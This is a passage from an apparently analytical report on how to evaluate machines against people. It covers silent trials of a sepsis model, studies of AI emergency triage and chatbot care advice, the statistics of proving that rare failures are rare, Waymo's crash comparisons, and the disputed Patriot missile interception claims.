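Silent trials can reveal several of these problems at once. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Very few had sepsis, and the model could easily tell most of them from the seriously ill. The overall AUC was 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases, it was 0.75, so the overall figure would have been of little use to a hospital that wanted help with those patients.

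The researchers also checked whether the model relied on doctors' suspicions. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under the definition used to train the model. But counting only scores from before the first lactate test reduced the AUC to 0.75.

| Possible cause | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Hard or tidy test cases | Run a silent trial on every patient who arrives, without selecting cases |
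| Answers in the training data | Validate externally on cases that became public after training ended |
| Different patients, equipment or records | Validate at the hospital that will use the machine, and score each patient group and type of equipment separately |
| A misleading cue | Score only the output from before the cue appears, and validate where the cue is absent |
| Untrained users | Watch a representative group of users work with the machine |
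| The machine's effect on the record | Measure performance in a silent trial, then compare groups with and without alerts |

A silent trial alone cannot detect the last two problems, because nobody acts on the machine's output. Many developers have not done even the simpler checks. Ashour (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed studies of AI triage and found that limited external validation was one of the main weaknesses.

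### Old tests of new machines

A field test can also make machines look worse than they now are. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. By September 2026, *Jev in Medicine* was using GPT-6 Sol as its example of a leading language model. Newer models may well choose the best response more often than the older ones, which did so 56% of the time when working alone. But the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could do little to close the gap between models working alone and people using them. To close it, newer models would have to ask about missing symptoms and make their advice easier to follow. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better benchmark scores will bring better results with real users.

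The AUC of 0.63 at Michigan is also a poor basis for judging Epic's second model, because it came from a test of the original. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, and the result gave them good reason to check how many patients their alert was missing.

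## Do machines triage emergency patients better than clinicians?

Emergency departments have to decide whom to treat first before they know what is wrong with most patients. Statistical models are better than conventional triage methods at predicting which patients will become critically ill. In three American departments, nurses recognised more of the critical patients after they started using such a model. In the best-known result in this field, a language model outscored two doctors at diagnosing emergency patients in Boston, not at triaging them. There is still no good evidence that machine-assisted triage saves lives.

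### What triage decides

A triage nurse asks why the patient has come, checks vital signs, and assigns a level of urgency. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes two widely used scales. The Emergency Severity Index, common in the United States, has five levels based on how urgent the problem is and how many hospital resources the patient will probably need. In the Manchester Triage System, used in Europe, symptom flowcharts lead to one of five colours, from red (immediate) to blue (non-urgent).

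A patient's triage level affects where they are treated and how long they wait. Departments assess the most urgent patients at once and often send the mildest cases to a fast-track area, while patients in the middle typically wait longer, as Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026).

A nurse can triage a patient correctly without a diagnosis. Suppose one patient has an obviously broken wrist and another is pale and confused, with low blood pressure. The first can safely wait. The second may be bleeding, infected or poisoned, and needs a doctor immediately in any of those cases. A nurse could also diagnose patients correctly much of the time and still triage them unsafely. One who assumed that every patient with chest pain had heartburn might often be right, but would eventually make someone with a heart attack wait.

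Under-triage, or rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is, can delay life-saving treatment. Over-triage, the opposite error, harms other patients because they share the same beds and staff.

Triage also lacks a firm reference standard. Researchers often use later events, such as death or admission to intensive care, but early treatment can prevent these. Others ask a panel of clinicians to choose the right triage level, but clinicians disagree. Staff may also change their view of a patient during a shift. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, based on observation of three Danish departments, describes triage as a dynamic process rather than a single act of classification. A test that scores one label per patient leaves out much of that process.

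### The Boston experiment

The study by Brodeur and colleagues began as a preprint whose title claimed "superhuman performance". *Science* published it on April 30, 2026, without "superhuman" in the title. Most of its experiments used written cases, but one used the records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

According to the preprint, the researchers randomly chose 80 patients who had come to the emergency room during a two-week period and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They could use 79 of the records, and the published version includes 76. For each patient, they extracted the information available on arrival, after an emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission. At each stage, OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) listed up to five possible diagnoses.

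Two other physicians had already determined each final diagnosis from the complete record, including follow-up visits. They graded the lists without knowing where each list came from. A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, appeared anywhere on it.

The blinding was unusually careful. Software extracted the diagnoses, spelled out abbreviations and put every list into the same format. Both graders had to guess whether a person or a machine had written each list, and both answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. One grader guessed correctly for 14.8% of the lists and could not tell for 83.5%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right, so some lists may still have had a recognisable style. The other grader's guesses were mostly wrong.

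| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (published version, 76 patients) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment (preprint, 79 patients) | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission (published version, 76 patients) | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The medical reference service epocrates gives the published results for arrival, and allenlimd also gives those for admission. The model did best at every point, and its lead over the better physician was largest on arrival, when the least information was available.

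### How much nine cases can show

o1 got 51 of the 76 patients right on arrival, and the better physician got 42 right. Whether chance could explain the nine-patient difference depends on how often the two disagreed, because patients whom both got right or both got wrong don't show which was better.

McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results like these, therefore counts only the disagreements. It divides the square of the lead by the number of disagreements, and the result must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the customary 5% level. If o1 was right in 15 of 21 disagreements and the physician in 6, the lead is 9 and the result is 81/21, or 3.86, which just passes. With the same lead and 23 disagreements, the next possible number because the lead is odd, the result is 81/23, or 3.52, which fails. Under an exact version of the test, which is safer with numbers this small, a lead of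 9 is significant only with 17 or fewer disagreements.

If the errors of o1 and the physician had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on 37 patients. The true number is probably lower, since some patients are hard for everyone, but it could easily be above or below 21. The preprint describes significance tests for several of its other experiments but gives only percentages for the emergency patients.

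The lead of 13 over the other physician is more secure, because it passes the simpler test if the two disagreed on no more than 43 patients. On admission, o1 led the better physician by only two patients, which is too few to pass the test however rarely they disagreed. allenlimd also notes that this difference is not significant.

Even a clearly significant lead would only show that o1 beat these two physicians on patients like these. Two people are too few to represent doctors generally, and both specialized in internal medicine. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objected that headlines said AI had beaten emergency doctors when the researchers had not tested any. Panthagani (2026), in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, argues that emergency doctors have far more practice at working from a few facts about a new patient. The physicians came closest to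 the model at admission, when internists normally take over. This fits Panthagani's explanation, but a simpler one is that the model's advantage shrinks as more facts become available. Testing emergency doctors as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Why this was not a test of triage

The information o1 received about each patient at arrival included the triage nurse's notes, a presumptive diagnosis and the urgency level the nurse had assigned. Because o1 already had the nurse's urgency level, the experiment could not show whether the model would have triaged these patients better than the nurse. The test also included only patients ill enough for doctors to admit, so it left out those who went home, the group in which most over-triage would occur.

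Scoring by final diagnosis may penalise good emergency practice. Panthagani explains that an emergency doctor's list of possible diagnoses deliberately favours conditions that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones. If a patient with chest pain turns out to have heartburn, a list of five deadly causes scores as a failure, even though those were the right conditions to rule out first. Panthagani suggests measuring how often machines and clinicians each miss a deadly diagnosis.

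Brodeur and colleagues did something close to this in a separate experiment with 18 teaching cases, each with a set of diagnoses that doctors must not miss. Given only the information from triage, the earlier o1-preview model included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than doctors or the older GPT-4 included. With so few cases, the result doesn't show that they are equally good, but o1-preview did not have the clear lead it had on other tasks, even though this task was the most relevant to triage.

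Some of the coverage ignored this distinction. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reported that the model "could conduct real world triage in emergency rooms". According to Panthagani, NPR later corrected its story. The researchers were more careful. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said it showed that the models' diagnostic ability holds up on real clinical data, but not that using them improves care. He thinks the most obvious use is to spot a doctor's diagnostic error before it does harm.

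That is still an important finding, since many earlier tests used tidy written cases. But Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that nobody has analysed which patients the model got wrong. An average could hide a dangerous concentration of errors among old people or those who speak little English.

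OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so it is now two years old, and a current model would probably score higher on the same records. But the test would still lack emergency doctors, and it would still measure diagnosis rather than triage.

### Predicting who is critically ill

Studies of triage itself mostly use statistical models trained on hospital records, not chatbots. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of models that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults in emergency departments. The combined AUC was 0.874, but results varied a good deal between studies. The expected range for the AUC in a new setting is about 0.80 to 0.92.

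Four studies compared a model directly with conventional triage, and the model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. Some of that difference may arise because a model can give every patient a slightly different probability, while a five-level triage scale puts many patients in the same level. The AUC counts a tie between a critical and a non-critical patient as half right, so a coarse scale lowers the AUC even if the nurse using it judges well.

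Ashour and El-Banna also modelled how better prediction could affect patient care, and estimated 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. If the low estimates are paired with each other, and the high estimates likewise, there would be three to four unnecessary urgent assessments for each extra critical patient caught. A department with 200 visits a day would make about one or two more of these assessments a day and catch another critical patient every one to four days. Many departments would accept that trade, although a full one might have to delay another patient. The figures depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where a hospital sets its threshold, and nobody has observed them in a working department.

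The largest direct comparison with nurses tested predictions of hospital admission rather than triage decisions. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, asked more than 500 triage nurses at seven hospitals to predict whether each patient would be admitted. The study covered nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The nurses were 81.6% accurate and identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted, epocrates reports. A model trained on more than a million earlier visits was 85.4% accurate and identified 70.8%.

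The nurses' figures imply that about 20% of patients were admitted, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been right about 80% of the time, almost as often as the nurses were. The two types of error are more informative than overall accuracy. Per 1,000 visits, the model would have identified about 12 more admissions than the nurses and raised about 26 fewer false alarms. A different choice of threshold can't explain both improvements.

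This is good evidence that a model can help a hospital plan its beds, but weaker evidence that it can judge urgency. A patient with a stable hip fracture will need a bed but may be able to wait, while one with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day.

### A triage tool in three working departments

The best evidence from actual use comes from a study by Andrew Taylor and colleagues, which Xi (2026) summarises in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*. Three emergency departments in one American health system introduced a triage tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared visits in the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with visits in the 180 days after, 174,648 in total.

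Levin and colleagues, including Taylor, describe how the tool works. When a patient arrives, it uses age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 on a five-level scale when the first two risks are high, and uses the risk of admission to choose among the lower levels. The nurse sees the recommendation and a written explanation within seconds, and can choose another level.

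| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-care patients whom nurses identified | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Patients in levels 1 and 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients in level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients in levels 4 and 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time from arrival to first care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The figures for critical-care patients and for time to the first care area come from iatroX, a maker of AI tools for clinicians, and the rest come from Levin and colleagues. If "identified" means that nurses put the patient in level 1 or 2, then nurses gave urgent ratings to more of the critical patients but to a smaller share of patients overall. Greater caution alone would have raised both shares, so either the sorting improved or the mix of patients changed.

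The patients probably changed somewhat, since the number of visits rose by 9% and the study began during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mix of illnesses was shifting. But an influx of people with minor problems can't explain everything, because the number of patients in level 3 fell by more than 4,000. The staggered introduction also makes it less likely that a single outside event caused the improvement. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

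A trial that assigned the tool at random would have been more convincing. The study also provides little evidence of how the tool would perform alone, because nurses made every decision. The tool is a conventional statistical model that predates current chatbots, so its results don't transfer to them.

Hospitals may still adopt such tools for financial reasons. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million between the two periods, mainly because they saw more patients. Levin and colleagues estimate that the operating margin grew by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Some of these researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.

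### Chatbots that advise whether to seek care

Many people now ask a chatbot whether they need to go to hospital. In 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test in *Nature Medicine* of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and compared its advice with the urgency levels three physicians had assigned. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of true emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases.

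The first figure, 51.6% before rounding, is based on only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it represents 33 of 64 responses to variants of those cases. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The variants changed details such as the patient's race and gender, so the 64 responses are far from independent. Given the standard version of each case, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four.

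Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original test had required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

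| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the graders, which were also language models, recorded this advice as C, meaning within 24 to 48 hours. Many of the answers also told the patient to go to hospital at once if some further sign was present, but the test used a single message, so there was no way to follow up.

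The effect of the format was inconsistent. In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. These results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it, and same-day advice could still be too slow for a severe asthma attack.

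OpenEvidence, a system designed for doctors, did better on the same 960 prompts. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that it under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, which would be 8 of the 64 responses. All of these errors occurred when the prompt gave only symptoms, and none when it also included objective findings.

OpenEvidence over-triaged 68.0% of the cases that could safely have been managed at home, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. The two were about equally cautious with mild cases and differed mainly in emergencies. Over-triage here means recommending care that wasn't needed, which can be as minor as telling someone to see a doctor in the next few weeks.

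A chatbot's stated confidence may not help users spot its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer. The models gave a high rating 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 trials in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency.

These tests compare chatbots with a panel's answers, so they can't show whether a nurse or doctor reading the same messages would do better. A physician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues reviewed 15 disputed answers and chose an urgency level within the range the benchmark accepted in only six. The researchers had picked difficult examples, but clinicians might well have scored far below 100% on the benchmark. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, writes that clinicians are currently better at real-world triage. That may be true,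 but the two studies discussed there tested a chatbot and members of the public, not clinicians.

The models in the Fraile Navarro study were current in early 2026, and newer versions have since replaced several of them. Better models may miss fewer emergencies, but four cases are too few to measure any improvement.

### Deaths and other outcomes

Ashour and El-Banna conclude that good predictions have not been shown to improve patients' outcomes. A recent study by Boğa does report fewer deaths with an AI system. It compared three triage methods among 18,000 adults at a public hospital in Istanbul in October 2024. Nurses used the AI system, Infermedica, which asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency level, for 6,000 patients, the Emergency Severity Index for another 6,000 and the Manchester system for the rest. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica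 than with the Manchester system, and 4.4% of Infermedica patients had complications, compared with 10.3% of Manchester patients.

There are strong reasons to doubt this result. Boğa describes the study as randomised in some passages and observational in others. The ethics committee approved it in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. The definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department, presumably by mistake.

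The number of deaths is also hard to believe. Boğa gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47 for the odds ratio. With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow requires roughly 370 or more deaths in the Manchester group, about 6% of its patients. Yet the study excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment.

Even proper randomisation would not have made the comparison fair, because all three groups were waiting for the same doctors. If Infermedica moved its patients forward, patients in the other groups would have waited longer, and their delay would have counted in Infermedica's favour. A department that used the system for everybody would not get that benefit. A better trial would assign the machine to whole departments, or to alternating weeks in the same department, and count deaths and serious harm among everyone who came,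 including patients the machine moved down the queue.

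## Why are claims about rare events so hard to prove?

Few emergency patients die, so a triage trial has to be large to compare death rates. The worst errors in air defence and driving are far rarer, so researchers need an enormous number of cases to show that a machine makes them less often than people do. When real targets are scarce, even a very accurate machine can raise mostly false alarms.

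### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify and engage incoming missiles largely automatically. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during 30 days of war in Iraq in 2003, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Suppose a system classifies 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly aircraft sorties, each once. If it detects 99% of the missiles and mistakes 0.1% of the aircraft for missiles, it raises about 9 true alarms (9 × 0.99) and 41 false ones (41,000 × 0.001). Friendly aircraft therefore trigger 82% of its alarms, even though it classifies 99.9% of all objects correctly.

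Better detection would hardly help, because the system already catches nearly every missile. To keep false alarms to no more than a tenth of all alarms, it would need at least nine true alarms for each false one. With only nine missiles, that allows about one false alarm in the whole war, or an error rate of about 1 in 41,000.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how many missiles are fired. If Iraq had fired 900, the same system would have raised 891 true alarms and the same 41 false ones, so only 4% of its alarms would have been false. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, US forces had prepared for heavy missile attacks. An exercise with hundreds of simulated missiles would have been a poor guide to how far they should trust an alarm in the war they actually fought.

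This calculation is simplified. The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units, and several could observe the same aircraft, so the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. With two million independent classifications, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 2 million to keep the expected number of false alarms to one. But repeated observations of one aircraft are not independent. An aircraft with a broken IFF transponder, the device that should identify it as friendly, may look suspicious to every battery it passes.

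The risk also varies between aircraft, since most never fly a path that resembles a missile's, and an alarm does not always lead to a launch. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. Even at that low rate, there were two friendly targets compared with nine hostile ones.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

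(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 41,000 would take 123,000, three times the number of sorties in the Iraq example.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The tester also can't repair the fault and keep the other 29,999 results unless there is good reason to think the repair changed nothing else. The trials also have to be representative. If all 30,000 took place in clear weather, they provide little evidence about performance in storms.

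### Showing that a machine makes fewer errors than people

An error-free record puts an upper limit on the machine's error rate but does not show how that rate compares with people's. Suppose people make an error in 1 case in 10,000 and a machine makes half as many. If people and the machine each judge n different cases, people will make n/10,000 errors on average and the machine n/20,000, a difference of n/20,000.

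The variance of a count of rare, independent errors is about equal to its expected value. The variances of the two counts add, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is about √(n/10,000 + n/20,000), or √(3n/20,000).

For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard deviations. If the expected gap were exactly that size, about half of all studies would miss the mark by chance. For 80% of studies to succeed, the expected gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total:

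n/20,000 = 2.8 × √(3n/20,000)

Squaring both sides and solving gives n = 2.8² × 3 × 20,000, or about 470,000 cases each for the people and the machine. In a typical study of this size, people would make 47 errors and the machine 23 or 24. The researchers would have to establish the correct answer in nearly a million cases to find about 70 errors.

The number of cases needed to compare people with a machine depends on how common errors are and how large the machine's advantage is. If people erred in 1 case in 100 and the machine halved that rate, about 4,700 cases per side would be enough to detect the difference. If people erred in 1 case in 10,000 and the machine eliminated 90% of those errors, the test would need roughly 106,000 cases per side. Giving both sides the same cases can reduce the number needed, but only to the extent that they fail on the same ones.

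### Identical copies and simulated trials

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue for software. Suppose 1,000 air defence batteries run the same program, which misidentifies every aircraft when a certain kind of radio interference is present. The interference occurs on one day in 1,000. Testers run 300 trials a day for 100 days, spread across the batteries.

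If interference makes every battery fail at once on an average of 1 day in 1,000, a 100-day test has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it. The testers would then have 30,000 clean trials and might conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, when the true average is 1 in 1,000. Because the fault depends on the day, they had only 100 independent trials, enough to rule out interference on more than about 3% of days.

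A thousand copies of one program are more likely to make the same mistake on the same day than a thousand human crews, though people can also share errors, for instance if they all learned the same bad rule. The copies can still provide a lot of evidence about the program's average performance if they work in many different conditions. But an update changes every copy at once, so the old record is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

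Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the results depend on how well the simulator matches the world. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that estimates a driverless car's crash rate in simulated traffic. Dangerous events may not occur there at realistic rates, so the developers adjust how often simulated human drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. They assume that if drivers make an error twice as often, it causes twice as many crashes. If this assumption is wrong, the estimated crash rate may be wrong too, and running more simulations would not correct it. A simulator is more reliable for finding failures than for proving that they are rare, because engineers can check whether a failure it reveals would happen on a real road.

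### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Driverless cars are the best-documented case in which researchers have compared rare harms using real-world exposure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), an influential report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

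| What the cars would have to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths during the test | 275 million |
| A death rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion |
| A reported injury rate 20% below the human rate | 161 million |
| A reported crash rate 20% below the human rate | 65 million |

The first row applies the 3/n rule again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The other rows use 80% power and a one-sided 5% test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

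Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 for the years since 2014.

However, the 11 billion miles apply to a car that is only 20% safer than human drivers. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a commentary on the RAND research, accepted that a car ten times better than people would need far fewer miles, but doubted that the first cars would be that good. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 92% chance of passing a 435-million-mile test that allows at most one fatal crash.

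### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million of those miles. It divides crashes into 11 types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

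Waymo now applies the same methods to its full record. Its cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the about 1,024 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They were in 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected.

The expected human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. Since about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, they multiply the human rate for injury crashes by about 1.5. They don't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which may slightly favour the human drivers.

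Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If researchers used the first figure as the human crash rate, a driverless car with the same record as each driver would look twice as dangerous.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor driverless crashes rather than adding missing human ones. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police. They kept 159, including doubtful cases. Sixty-four of these involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes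 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

Sixty-four crashes were enough because the difference was so large. The smaller categories had too few crashes to prove much. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times the human rate. In Waymo's later and much larger data, crashes that injured cyclists were 86% below the human benchmark.

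### Disputes over the comparison

The two groups use very different human baselines. The table gives vehicles involved in injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS figures cover 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's own rates run to June 2026.

| City | Human drivers (IIHS) | Human drivers (Waymo's benchmark) | Waymo's cars (Waymo's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
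| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between Waymo's and the IIHS's baselines for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is more than five times the IIHS figure. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, while Waymo's method gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which probably explains much of the gap left after that correction. Waymo's approach is fairer to a taxi that works mainly in the dense parts of a city, but it makes the result depend on a more complicated adjustment. Waymo's injury rates would be 47% to 63% below even the lower IIHS baselines, so the dispute is mainly about how large its advantage is.

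The IIHS method depends on judging short descriptions that the companies wrote themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort similar descriptions. In 46% of the crashes where the company had named a police agency elsewhere in its report, the model judged the crash too minor to report, and the description didn't mention the police.

The IIHS researchers also found signs of police involvement in about 92 (16%) of the crashes they had excluded as too minor. Adding these to the 159 they kept would raise the total by 58%. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, its crash rate would rise to about 2 per million miles, still half the human rate.

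Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow an automated vehicle with little damage because it can't resume driving itself. A study that counted every crash with a tow as serious would make automated vehicles look more dangerous than they are.

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures because fewer people can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed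 in any vehicle were also 82% below the human benchmark. Empty seats therefore can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right baseline for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mix of drivers, but beating it does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Testing that is hard because nobody has a reliable count of the miles such people drive. Newer safety equipment in human-driven cars seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90%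 fewer than people driving the latest cars.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles does not remove every difference in driving conditions. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than human drivers do, the comparison understates its advantage.

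Waymo's results also do not carry over to other companies, and no other operator publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. Waymo's figures combine many software versions, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to see when most of the miles came from earlier versions.

The evidence is weakest on deaths. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes freeways. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it reports fatal crashes together with serious injuries.

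In the meantime, Waymo's researchers have simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But all of the original crashes involved human drivers, so the experiment could not reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

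## What does the record of automated air defence show?

Armed forces publish much less about automated weapons than Waymo does about the safety of its cars, so their claims are harder to dispute. Later reviews did not support the best-known claim about such a weapon, that the American Patriot system stopped nearly every Iraqi Scud missile it engaged in 1991. In 2003 Patriot did far better against missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft. Crews and pilots making their own decisions have made similar mistakes, and the public evidence doesn't show whether people or machines make them more often.

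### The Scud claims of 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. On February 15, 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air defence system, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. Brigadier General Robert Drolet later explained to Congress that "intercepted" meant a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky, which means a Scud could count as intercepted and still explode in a city.

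In December 1991 the Army estimated Patriot's success rate at over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel. By April 1992 it had lowered these estimates to over 70% and over 40%.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked the claims against news footage. They looked for the moment when each Patriot exploded, estimated its distance from the Scud, and followed the Scud to see whether its warhead exploded on the ground. In a 1992 statement to Congress, *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, Postol concluded that the success rate might be well below 10%, possibly zero.

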